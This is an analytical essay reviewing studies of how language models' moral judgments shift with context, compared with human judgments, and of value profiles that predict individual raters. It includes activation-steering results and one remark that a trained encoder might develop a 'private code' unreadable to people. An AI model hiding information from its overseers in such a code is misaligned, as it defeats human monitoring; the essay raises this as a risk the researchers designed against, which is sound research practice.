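Here *x* is the base scenario, *v(x)* is the same scenario with one variation, and *a\** is the action that breaks the rule. Each *p* is the probability that the model chooses that action, averaged over three wordings of the question. Sauter and Schirmer gave the two options in both orders and repeated each question ten times, giving 60 answers per version. If a model chose to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers for the base scenario and 21 of 60 when the hostages were family, its probabilities would be 0.20 and 0.35, and the shift would be 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Averaging over wordings and orders makes the result depend less on how the question is asked.

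The 22 models tested in November 2025 ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 usually followed the rule. Adding a variation moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The table compares the averages for open models (whose weights anyone can download) and closed ones with the answers of 132 people, who saw a smaller set of 20 scenarios.

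| Group | Chose to break the rule in the base version | Consequentialist shift | Emotional shift | Relational shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 open models | 42.8% | +11.1 | +5.8 | +4.8 |
| 7 closed models | 31.0% | +9.1 | +7.7 | +6.3 |
| 132 people | 56.8% | +8.3 | +10.5 | +12.2 |

The averages combine results that differ widely by model and by rule. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, moved 17.5 points for the consequentialist variation, while GPT-5.1 moved 5.3. Across models, family ties moved answers by 15.7 points when the rule was against depriving anyone of pleasure, but by only 4.1 when it was against killing.

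Sauter and Schirmer turned off step-by-step reasoning for their main results. When they turned it on for two models, the shifts changed by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen3-8B's consequentialist shift fell from 17.5 to 11.6. This suggests that the main findings don't depend on reasoning being off, although the check covered only two models.

They also conclude that the size of the shift does not depend on how strictly a model follows the rules in the base scenarios. They fitted a line predicting how often each model breaks the rules in the varied scenarios from how often it does so in the base scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that strict and lenient models shift by the same amount. The slopes were 1.07 for the consequentialist variation, 0.87 for the emotional and 0.89 for the relational. All three confidence intervals include 1, but those for the emotional and relational variations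 extend down to 0.72 and 0.74. With only 22 models, the study could easily miss a moderate tendency for stricter models to shift more.

### Is a shift a good sign?

Whether a judgment should change depends on the variation. The consequentialist version adds a benefit, preventing further crimes, so anyone who thinks consequences matter has somewhat more reason to kill the leader. The emotional version adds hardly any facts, because readers would already expect hostages to be terrified. A model that changes its judgment because of the screams may just be reacting to vivid writing. The relational version changes who is in danger, and moral theories disagree about whether that should matter. Sauter and Schirmer chose the three variations because psychologists have found that such changes affect people's judgments, but that finding doesn't show that people's judgments should change.

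All three variations also make killing the leader easier to justify. The dataset has no version that makes it harder, for example by making him a frightened teenager, and none that changes only an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the gang's van. A model that became more willing to break the rule after any edit to the description would therefore look sensitive to context. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they lack controls for irrelevant changes.

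The consequentialist and emotional descriptions are on average 10 to 13 words longer than the base ones, so length could explain some of those shifts. But the models also shifted on the relational descriptions, which are only one or two words longer, so length is unlikely to explain everything. The models could still be reacting to the word "family".

### Do models shift where people shift?

In the human survey, 132 participants each saw one version of each of the 20 scenarios and were asked to follow their gut feeling. Most were young, and 86% had a European cultural background. Their judgments shifted towards breaking the rule under all three variations, most of all when breaking it would help someone close to them. Most of the models, by contrast, reacted most strongly to explicit consequences. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people's quick intuitions respond more to relationships and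 emotions than to calculations. The contrast is plausible but not firmly established, because the confidence intervals for the three human shifts overlap heavily and the model averages come from different scenarios.

They then compared each model with people in two ways. For the base scenarios, they sorted the answers into "breaks the rule", "follows the rule" and "ambiguous", and counted how often the model and the people landed in the same category. For the variations, they calculated a rank correlation, which measures whether the scenarios that moved people most also moved the model most. Here are some of the results:

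| Model | Agreement on base scenarios | Consequentialist correlation | Emotional correlation | Relational correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people on only seven of the 20 base scenarios, but its judgments shifted with context more like people's than most other models' did. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on more of the base scenarios than OpenHermes, but its shifts were less like theirs. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on base scenarios doesn't imply agreement on shifts.

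A model can agree with people on the base scenarios and still not change its judgments when they do. For example, about a third of people might break the rule in each of two scenarios, and a variation might raise that share to half in scenario A but leave it unchanged in B. A model that starts at 20% in both, stays there in A and rises to 50% in B agrees with people on both base cases and gets both shifts wrong. In a scenario where the military orders you to stand down while civilians are at risk, every variation changed people's judgments a lot and the models' barely at all. Later training matters too. Three of the tested models, including OpenHermes, are further-trained versions of the same base model, Mistral 7B. They agreed with people on 35% to 40% of the base scenarios, but the correlations between their shifts and people's under the emotional variation ranged from −0.01 to 0.61.

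However, the separation between agreeing with people on base scenarios and shifting as people do is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Across all 22 models, the average of a model's three correlations has a correlation of about 0.6 with its agreement on the base scenarios. Models that agree with people on base cases therefore tend to shift more like people, with OpenHermes as the most striking exception, but the tendency is too loose to infer one from the other for a particular model.

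The survey is also too small to support firm conclusions about individual models. Its 132 participants provide about 33 answers for each version of a scenario, so chance alone would make the measured shift vary by around 11 points from scenario to scenario. The human shifts for the consequentialist variation varied by about that much in total, so many of the differences the models had to match may have been noise. With 20 scenarios, a correlation also has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only six of the 66 do. With a bigger survey, some models might turn out to follow people's shifts quite closely.

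### Turning the shift up or down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control how much a model shifts. They used *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on pairs of base scenarios and variations, and subtracted the activations for each base scenario from those for its variation. For each type of variation, they averaged these differences into one direction, giving more weight to pairs where the model had moved further towards breaking the rule. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations for 32 scenarios they had held back.

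The method worked in that the shift rose and fell with the multiple. Each unit moved it by 2.2 points for the consequentialist variation, 2.6 for the emotional and 1.7 for the relational. At those rates, subtracting about four units would cancel the consequentialist shift, and about one unit the emotional shift. Scores on general benchmarks fell by one to three points. Sauter and Schirmer tested only this model and say the result may not carry over to others.

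It is less clear what they were controlling. Adding the same direction to the base scenarios, which contain no new detail, moved the model towards breaking the rule by similar amounts. They describe this as simulating the variation, but the direction could equally be mostly a general push towards rule-breaking, which would make the model more lenient without making it better at noticing circumstances. Applying it to scenarios where the new detail favours the rule would help distinguish these explanations. If the direction represents sensitivity to context, it should make the model stricter in those cases.

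### Changes that should make no difference

Several other studies test whether judgments stay the same when they should. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit the posts, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault. These four models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

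| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A line of self-presentation, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| Rewritten in the first person without the forum's conventions | 21.3% |
| Rewritten in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message | 22.5% |
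| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

Developers use the system message to give a model standing instructions, and users usually don't see it. Moving the instructions there, without changing them or the dilemma, changed more than a fifth of the verdicts.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% for trivial edits as noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on about 8.3% of posts even without any edits. The two figures aren't quite comparable. The 8.3% is the share of posts for which three runs did not all agree, whereas the 7.5% compares a single answer with the majority of three. When two runs out of three agree, only one answer departs from the majority, so the comparable noise level is probably between a third and two-thirds of 8.3%. Trivial edits therefore seem to have a small effect of their own. One type of edit also removed a sentence, which could occasionally have been one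 that mattered.

They attribute the large effect of rewriting to narrative perspective. But the forum's posts are already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite kept the same perspective but still changed 21.3% of the verdicts. It also changed the wording of the prompt and the setting, from a forum with its own customs and slang to a general ethical question. The change from first to third person seems to account for only about six percentage points of the effect.

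The lines of self-presentation are harder to classify. "They've done this kind of thing before" is evidence about the other person, so changing the verdict may be reasonable. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds little information, yet it made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When he ended with this line instead of a question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. That change is defensible, since a man who is sure he is right may have been pushier than he admits, but one sentence is weak evidence of that.

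The results for different instructions come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of posts from each type of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable kind. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of less stable verdicts, which somewhat exaggerates the influence of the instructions relative to the edits. The 55% for no instructions also includes errors made when another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and the two people who checked a sample of those replies agreed on the category only 66% of the time. Even so, these problems are unlikely to fully explain an effect of more than 20% from moving the same instructions. Reasoning models did no better, with 19.4% of verdicts changing across the different instructions.

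All four main models are from 2024 or early 2025. A newer test of eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives more encouraging results. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases written by GPT-5.4. The researchers paired each case with an unrelated emotional or neutral story, irrelevant details, or an earlier chat on another topic. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features with and without these additions. The test does not cover verdicts.

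Kilov and colleagues compared the lists by converting each feature into a sentence embedding and measuring how similar it was to the closest feature on the other list. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 means identical. Lists for completely unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions did change the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and type of addition. The researchers interpret this as a change in how finely the models divided up the same content.

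The comparison with unrelated cases sets a low bar. Suppose a model lists five features that each match at 0.90, and an irrelevant story makes it replace one of them with something that matches at only 0.60. The average falls to 0.84, which is still within the reported range, even though the model has lost one of the five features that mattered. Kilov and colleagues accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect such changes. They showed that it can detect serious failures, since a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the level for unrelated cases in several conditions. The study lacks a similarity score for two lists from the same unedited case, which would show how close 0.86 is to perfect.

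Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could pass by giving generic answers. A list such as "honesty, harm, fairness" would barely change when details were added, but it would also barely change if the facts did. MORPH-1K has only irrelevant changes and Contextual MoralChoice has only potentially relevant ones, so neither is a full test. Chandak and colleagues came closer by both rewording their clinical cases and reversing the ethical content.

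### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even if a model passed both halves, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* article on evaluating moral competence that right outputs would not show that it had the right reasons. A model might have learned that stories about saving one's family tend to end with someone breaking a rule and being forgiven. Its judgments would then shift much as people's do, without the model recognizing why the family tie is relevant. They also call for tests of how models handle the many moral and non-moral factors that can bear on a decision, since a test that varies only one factor can't show how a model deals with several at once.

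Sauter and Schirmer think something like this explains their results. They describe the shifts as "pattern-based mimicry", partly because some models overreact to particular phrases. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately when the description mentioned the harm a ban would prevent, while some models reversed their choice completely. But a convinced utilitarian might reverse too, so the reaction alone doesn't show whether a model has a reason for changing its choice.

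Better-designed cases could reduce the uncertainty. One set could use the word "family" where it is irrelevant to the judgment, for instance by having the gang hide in a family restaurant. Another could describe a close relationship without the usual words, such as a neighbour who raised you after your parents died. A model that responds to the word would shift in the first set, and one that responds to the relationship would shift in the second. Kaleido would make this test more informative than most models would, because it would show which value's score had changed, though not why.

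### Should a model shift as people do?

Using people as the standard for models assumes that people's judgments shift in the right way. Sauter and Schirmer leave open whether this is true, and warn that copying human sensitivity could build human biases into models, especially favouritism towards one's own group. They describe three positions. The first is that models should decline to judge moral dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer reject this because users can get around refusals and models that assist with decisions will have to deal with moral questions anyway. The second is that models should weigh circumstances roughly as people do, and the third is that models should apply rules consistently, however someone frames the case.

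The case for consistency is strongest in institutions. Housing applicants in the same circumstances should be treated the same, even if one writes more movingly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise the related concern that outcomes that depend on presentation unfairly favour people who present themselves well. Their results suggest that the models they tested would fall short of this standard. The objection to consistency is that it can mean ignoring relevant differences, such as the difference between a routine request and an emergency. Ross would add that rules conflict, so a model can't settle every case just by applying them.

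Some moral philosophers would also reject human shifts on principle. Peter Singer argued in 1981 that reason extends moral concern outwards from kin to all beings that can feel. On a strictly impartial view of this kind, whether the hostages are your family has no bearing on whether it is right to kill the gang's leader, so the 12-point human shift is a mistake. Those who believe in special obligations would reply that parents who felt no extra duty to save their own children would be overlooking something morally important.

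The appropriate degree of sensitivity may also depend on where people use a model. In *ValueCompass*, Hua Shen and colleagues (2024) compared the values that people and language models endorse in settings such as education, healthcare and collaborative writing, and found that these values varied with the setting. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need low sensitivity to context and a personal assistant higher sensitivity.

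Their relational scenarios mix up two roles that this distinction would separate. Describing the hostages as "your family" puts the model in the position of a relative. In practice, a model more often advises a relative or helps an institution decide between strangers. An adviser can recognise that a daughter has special duties to her mother without sharing them, whereas a system that allocates hospital beds should give no weight to the mother's relationship to its operator. Testing models on the same question from each position could show whether they can tell these roles apart.

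## Explaining why people judge differently

Participants in Sauter and Schirmer's survey chose to break the rule in about 57% of their answers to the unvaried dilemmas. That average doesn't show who chose to break it or how they saw the dilemmas differently from those who didn't. Sorensen and colleagues claim that Kaleido can help explain this kind of variation, and "explain" could mean three things here.

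Suppose Ana would tell a friend a white lie and Ben would not. A model could *flag* the lie as a case people will disagree about, without predicting who will take which side. It could *predict* from their other judgments that Ana will accept the lie and Ben will reject it. Or it could *name the value* behind each judgment, for instance that Ana put her friend's feelings first and Ben put honesty first. Researchers can check a flag with a group's answers to the same case, but to check a prediction they need several answers from the same person. To check a named value, they need evidence of why the person judged that way, which ratings alone may not provide. For example, Ben might refuse to lie because he is bad at it, and a model that attributed his refusal to valuing honesty would predict his answer correctly but get his reason wrong.

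### How evenly the reasons divide

Kaleido flags cases through the decision rule, which gives each situation a share of support, opposition and "either". *Entropy* measures how even those shares are:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here *p* stands for each share in turn and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when one label takes everything. With three labels it can't exceed ln 3, about 1.10, which it reaches when each label takes a third. The invented scores for the white lie gave shares of 36%, 45% and 19%, so

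H = 0.36 × 1.022 + 0.45 × 0.799 + 0.19 × 1.661 = 1.04

That is 95% of the maximum. The table compares it with other cases from the discussion of the rule.

| Case | Supports | Opposes | Either | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The white lie (invented scores) | 36% | 45% | 19% | 1.04 |
| The white lie, for a user who ignores honesty | 65% | 16% | 18% | 0.88 |
| Cycling to work (Kaleido's own scores) | 68% | 9% | 23% | 0.82 |
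| An act that every value on the list opposes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Sorensen and colleagues reason that when values conflict, the verdict depends on which value a person puts first, so people's verdicts should vary more. This is plausible, but disagreement depends on how people weigh the reasons, which the entropy of a list of reasons doesn't measure. Cycling to work has three-quarters of the maximum entropy, but few people find it morally troubling. Similarly, if a friend asks you to wake her at five so that she can catch a train, her rest counts against doing it and your promise counts in favour, yet hardly anyone would hesitate to wake her.

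Missing information also affects the measure. For example, the kiss between Leticia and Marco could be scored only on affection and consent, with every score 0 or 1. If the description leaves out whether Marco agrees, affection supports the kiss and consent gets "either", so the entropy is 0.69. If he agrees, both values support the kiss and the entropy is 0. If he refuses, affection supports it and consent opposes it, so the entropy is 0.69 again. Almost everyone would condemn the kiss he refused, and most people would want to ask a question about the one that leaves out his response. Both have the same entropy, as do cases on which people really do disagree.

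An incomplete description can also leave the entropy low. If every value on the list got "either", the entropy would be 0, the same as for genocide. One remedy would be to fill in the missing detail each way and recompute the entropy. A case whose entropy stays high each time is a better candidate for real disagreement, and the kiss would rightly fail that test.

### Two tests of the flag

Sorensen and colleagues tested the measure on two collections. MoralChoice, the source of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, contains 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. In Social Chemistry, a collection of social norms, crowdworkers estimated what share of people would probably agree that an act is good or bad. The team counted a norm as uncontroversial if the estimate was at least 99% and as controversial if it was below 50%. In both collections, entropy helped predict which group a case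 belonged to, although Kaleido was not trained to predict either label.

Neither MoralChoice nor Social Chemistry includes a count of how people actually split on each case. MoralChoice's dilemmas were written to be either ambiguous or unambiguous, so the test shows that entropy can distinguish the two kinds. Other differences between them, such as how many considerations the text mentions, may have contributed to that result. Social Chemistry records crowdworkers' guesses about other people's opinions, and those guesses may be poor if a crowdworker's friends are like-minded.

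The cut-offs for Social Chemistry also make the task easier, because they drop every norm with an estimate between 50% and 99%, where moderate disagreement would lie. It is also odd to treat an estimate below 50% as a sign of controversy, because if only 5% of people think an act is bad, nearly everyone agrees that it isn't.

To turn entropy into a yes-or-no flag, the team chose the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 combines the proportion of flagged cases that are ambiguous with the proportion of ambiguous cases that are flagged. If the team chose the threshold on the same cases that they scored, the score is too high, but only slightly, because one threshold fitted to more than a thousand cases can't overfit much. The baseline is a bigger concern, because flagging every scenario in MoralChoice would catch all the ambiguous ones and be right about 680 of 1,367, which already gives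 an F1 of 0.66. A more informative measure, which needs no threshold, is how often a randomly chosen ambiguous scenario has higher entropy than a randomly chosen unambiguous one.

### From a person's ratings to a profile

Entropy can't predict how Ana or Ben in particular will answer. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater in a short text called a *value profile*, and a language model then predicts the rater's answers from it. The method has four steps.

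1. The researchers take everything one person has rated and split it at random into two parts, with at least two ratings in each.
2. A language model called the *encoder* reads the first part and writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the person may hold. Its instructions ask for general beliefs that could apply elsewhere, and add that it is "okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive".
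3. A second model, the *decoder*, reads the profile and a new item, and gives a probability for each answer the person could choose.
4. The researchers compare those probabilities with the person's actual answers in the second part.

The team trained only the decoder, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The encoder just followed its instructions, and they tried two sizes of Gemma 2 and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in that role. They left the encoder untrained partly to keep the profiles readable. An encoder trained to help the decoder might learn to write in a private code, using phrases that carry information but don't mean what they seem to mean.

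The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested how well it predicted the other half's answers. They repeated this with five different splits.

### Measuring what a profile adds

For each answer, the decoder's *loss* is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. Suppose a decoder that has no information about Ana gives a probability of 0.5 to her accepting the white lie, and she does accept it. The loss is 0.69. If her profile includes "puts kindness before strict honesty" and the decoder gives 0.8 instead, the loss falls by 0.47 to 0.22. A misleading profile raises the loss more than a good one lowers it. If the profile had lowered the probability to 0.2, the loss would have risen to 1.61.

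The information in a profile is the average of these changes over all the held-out answers:

information = average loss without the profile − average loss with it

The unit is the *nat*, which comes from the natural logarithm. The researchers trained one decoder that received nothing about the rater and a separate one for each kind of information, so that each kind was tested with a decoder trained to use it. They call the result *usable* information because it includes only what the decoder can extract. It is negative when the extra text makes predictions worse.

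Profiles were compared with two alternatives, the person's demographic details (such as age, sex, education and religion) and up to 32 of the person's own earlier ratings pasted into the prompt.

### Results on six collections of ratings

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions on public life in the United States | 10,000 | 731,000 |
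| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a comment is toxic | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Whether a chatbot conversation is toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an act is moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas | Opinion questions in the United Kingdom | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot replies is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |

The Habermas and PRISM datasets were too small for firm results. On PRISM, profiles appeared to keep 220% of the information in the examples they came from, which can only be noise. The researchers therefore concentrate on the other four datasets. The next table shows the loss without any information about the rater, and how much each kind of information lowered it, with Gemini writing the profiles.

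| Dataset | Loss with no information | Demographics | Profile | Examples | Profile as a share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0.852 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Raw examples helped most on every dataset. Profiles came next and demographics last, except on OpinionQA, where demographics did slightly better than profiles. That exception comes almost entirely from politics. Political ideology alone was worth 0.091, against 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex. Overall, the demographic columns that describe identity were worth 0.015, and those that describe values were worth 0.106. People who call themselves "conservative" are giving a very short profile of their own values, so the exception is weak evidence for predicting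 people's judgments from the groups they were born into.

The ranking needs careful interpretation, because we would expect profiles to predict better than demographic details in most cases. A profile summarises a person's own answers to the same kind of question, while demographic details include no answers. On the hate-speech data, even knowing that someone had been the target of toxic comments did not measurably improve predictions. How someone rated earlier comments is a much better guide to their next rating than who they are. The profile was as informative as eight raw examples on OpinionQA, and as between four and eight on Hatespeech-Kumar and DICES.

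Sorensen and colleagues emphasise that profiles preserve over 70% of the usable information in the examples. They describe the profile as a compression of the same examples that the decoder saw in the largest example condition. According to their implementation notes, though, the encoder read every rating in the first part of the split, while the decoder saw at most 32 of them, or 16 for DICES. The 160 DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each, so their profiles summarised about 200 on average. The 71% figure for DICES therefore compares a summary of about 200 ratings with the first 16 of them, and the summary probably preserved a smaller share of the information in all 200. The mismatch is smaller for the other two datasets with human raters, who gave about 43 ratings each on Hatespeech-Kumar and 73 on OpinionQA.

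Seventy per cent of the examples' information is also a modest amount, since a profile lowered the loss by only 11% or 12% on the three datasets of people. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.3% on OpinionQA, from 70.5% to 74.8% on Hatespeech-Kumar, and from 71.8% to 75.7% on DICES. The uncertainty that remains depends on how good the profile and the decoder are, so the researchers go too far when they propose treating it as randomness that knowledge of people's values can't reduce. On OpinionQA, adding demographics to the profile removed another 0.041 of it. Most of that dataset's demographic information is about politics and religion, so some of what the profile had missed was presumably about values.

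The quality of a profile also depends on which model wrote it. On DICES, profiles written with the two Gemma models as encoders led to worse predictions than providing no information, by 0.015 for the smaller model and 0.038 for the larger. All the models are from Google and date from 2024, so better encoders might now preserve more information.

### Raters that are not people

ValuePrism gives the best result in the table, but its labels come from GPT-4 instead of human raters. The researchers therefore treated each value, right or duty as if it were a rater. For example, the "ratings" of the right to privacy are the valence labels that GPT-4 gave it in different situations. The encoder uses some of these labels to infer what the "rater" cares about, and the decoder then predicts the other labels.

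Each of these raters has a name, so the inferred profile can be checked against the right answer. A decoder matched GPT-4's label 80.1% of the time when given the name and 77.3% of the time when given the inferred profile. The profile recovered about four-fifths of the information the name provides, measured in nats. This shows that a model can infer a description of a value from a pattern of judgments when the judge applies that single value consistently. It does not show that the same works for people, who hold many values and weigh them differently from case to case. The drop in loss was 34% for ValuePrism's values, about three times the drop for people.

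The set-up also confuses verdicts with valences, which the Kaleido work keeps apart. The decoder's question, whether an act is moral, immoral or dependent on context, calls for a verdict, but the answers are valences. In GPT-4's entry for declaring your income to the tax authorities, the right to privacy opposes the act. The set-up would treat this right as a rater who thinks that filing an honest tax return is immoral, but people who care about privacy mostly pay their taxes.

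So the claim of "over 70%" rests on four datasets. Three contain data from people, on political opinions and offensive language, with shares of 71% to 76%. The fourth concerns the morality of acts and has labels but no human raters, so the study does not test predictions of whether Ana and Ben would accept a white lie.

### Sorting people into groups

Individual profiles can be intrusive and may overfit, so the researchers also looked for a few profiles that would serve everyone. They picked 100 profiles at random as candidates. The decoder predicted the answers to every item under each candidate, which gave a loss for each pairing of person and profile. A search procedure then chose two, four or eight candidates to minimize the total loss when each person was assigned the best-fitting one. New raters join the group whose profile best fits a few of their ratings. Unlike older methods of grouping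 people by their answers, this one doesn't need raters to have judged the same items.

The table shows how much of the information in raw examples the groups kept, next to the figure for individual profiles.

| Dataset | Own profile | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 74% | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 76% | −5% | 37% | 46% |
| DICES | 71% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
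| ValuePrism | 94% | 0% | 20% | 23% |

On OpinionQA, one of the two groups was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. On DICES, the four groups did not line up with any demographic category. ValuePrism's raters did not group well, which is expected if each "rater" is a different value. The hate speech data falls somewhere in between, and the researchers can't tell whether people there really differ in many ways or whether their search missed the best groups.

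Sorensen's dissertation claims that such groups predict far better than demographic ones, and this is right for the two datasets on offensive language. On DICES, two groups improved prediction by 0.064, compared with 0.002 for sorting people by country. On Hatespeech-Kumar, four groups improved it by 0.029, compared with 0.010 for the best demographic question, which was about the importance of religion. The lead is much smaller on OpinionQA, where four groups improved prediction by 0.109 and political ideology by 0.091.

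In the DICES row, with four or eight groups to choose from, a borrowed profile predicted people better than the profile Gemini had written for them. One reason is that the search picks profiles by how well they predict, while Gemini got no feedback on whether its profiles helped. Another is that the researchers trained a new decoder on the groups. With only four profiles in use, the decoder could learn how each group tends to answer and use the profile only to identify the group, regardless of its content. Accurate prediction from a group's profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile describes the group's members.

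### Predicting which items divide people

The decoders are well calibrated, which matters if someone wants to use their probabilities. Much of the calibration came from training. Before this training, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 was more accurate than the base model on five of the six datasets, but it had a higher loss on four of them because its probabilities were less reliable. Decoders given other information, or none, were about as well calibrated as those given profiles, so calibration isn't a reason to prefer profiles.

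A model that makes calibrated predictions for individuals can also flag divisive items by simulating a crowd. For each item, the researchers took 100 profiles that they had not derived from that item and calculated how likely two of these simulated raters were to give the same answer. If one rater has a 70% chance of calling a comment toxic and another has a 40% chance, they agree with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the crowd and compared the result with how often the item's real raters had agreed.

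This test is more direct than the ones for Kaleido's entropy because it uses recorded answers, but it found only a weak relationship. Predicted and actual agreement were positively related in all three datasets where the test was possible, but the relationship was significant only for Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism. Predictions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in actual agreement (R² below 0.2). Sorensen and colleagues conclude that the simulated crowd has some explanatory power but is not yet a precise tool.

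They point out that the observed agreement is noisy, with about five raters per item. If five people answer a yes-or-no question, the share of pairs who agree can only be 100%, 60% or 40%, so even a perfect forecast would match this coarse measure poorly. For ValuePrism, the test measures whether GPT-4's considerations about an act point the same way, which is close to what Kaleido's entropy measures. So only one significant result, on offensive comments, comes from real people who disagree.

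### Is the profile the person's reason?

A profile that predicts well may still be wrong about why the person answered as they did. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, and that the encoder may then pick one arbitrarily. Suppose Ana accepts the white lie, praises a dull school play and pretends to like a present. She might care about people's feelings, dislike confrontation, or think that small lies harm nobody. All three profiles predict the same answer about a bad haircut. Their predictions would differ only in another kind of case, such as one where a kind but awkward truth would do her friend more good than the lie. The more a person's rated items resemble each other, the harder it is to tell which profile is right. The instruction to be speculative probably makes this worse, because it encourages the encoder to list values that the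 ratings barely support.

Many of the published profiles also contain things that aren't values. The two groups on DICES differ mainly in sensitivity. One profile includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity", while the other includes "Sensitivity to potential harm". A narrow definition of toxicity is a way of using a word, so two people could be equally upset by an insult and still label it differently because one of them reserves "toxic" for threats. The more sensitive group's profile ends with "Inconsistency in application of criteria", which describes how someone fills in a form. Some of the opinion profiles written by the smallest encoder repeat the survey. For example, one describes a person who supports free tuition at public colleges and believes that schools have a positive effect. This may help to predict related answers, but it only restates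 the opinions that a value was supposed to explain.

In one test of whether the words in the profiles mean what they seem to mean, the researchers compared the decoder's predictions for each item under 100 profiles and picked the two profiles whose predictions differed most. They then gave Gemini both profiles and both sets of probabilities and asked which belonged together. In their example, the question is whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The decoder gives "moral" 92% under a profile that stresses individual liberty and 3% under one that stresses the collective good, and Gemini matched them correctly. Its accuracy was between 90% and 96% on five datasets and 80% on PRISM, compared with 50% for guessing.

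So the decoder seems to respond to profiles in ways that make ordinary sense, which counts against the worry about a private code. But picking the two most different predictions makes the task as easy as possible, and Gemini also wrote the profiles. If it tends to use "values respectful discourse" to mean a strict rater, it will recognise that usage where a human reader might not. Asking people to do the matching would be an easy way to settle this. Even a perfect score would show only that the text guides the decoder, not that it is true of the rater, because no rater took part in the test.

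Another experiment examined people's own reasons more directly. The Habermas raters had written a few sentences to justify each opinion, and the researchers trained a decoder to predict these justifications instead of the ratings. The raters' earlier examples helped, but profiles and demographics made no significant difference. If profiles captured people's reasons, one would expect them to help most here. The researchers offer two explanations. Examples also reveal a person's style, such as always starting with the same phrase, which a list of values can't convey. Habermas is also the smallest of the six datasets, and profiles gave little benefit there even for predicting ratings. The result is therefore inconclusive, but this is the right kind of experiment, and a larger version that scored the content of the reasons separately from their style would be worth running.

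For Kaleido the gap is wider, because it doesn't link its values to anyone. It can list honesty and the friend's well-being as opposing considerations, which gives a reader possible reasons why Ana and Ben disagree. If the survey of 613 Americans had asked for each person's verdict on the act, as well as which considerations they agreed with, it could have shown whether the people who endorsed honesty were the ones who condemned the lie.

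Sorensen's dissertation words the claim for profiles more cautiously, as inferring values that "could have led to" a person's judgments. The evidence supports that version. To show that the values did lead to the judgments, researchers would need to ask the person about items on which rival profiles disagree. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a similar system, which would select the items most likely to reveal a rater's values. They also suggest estimating a value's relevance to an item from how much knowing the value improves the prediction for that item. This would base relevance on people's answers, whereas Kaleido's relevance score is based on GPT-4's lists. They propose both ideas as applications and don't test them.

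### Editing and endorsing a profile

A guess about someone's values can do harm even when it is accurate. Sorensen and colleagues note that people may not want their values exposed. This could easily happen, since the groups their method formed on OpinionQA reflected people's politics, though it was given their ratings and not their politics. Profiles can also be wrong, because they generalise from a few ratings to a whole outlook, although the researchers hope they will reduce the false generalisations that come from treating people as members of a demographic group. The researchers tested only profiles in English, and they expect worse results for people whose values are hard to put into words.

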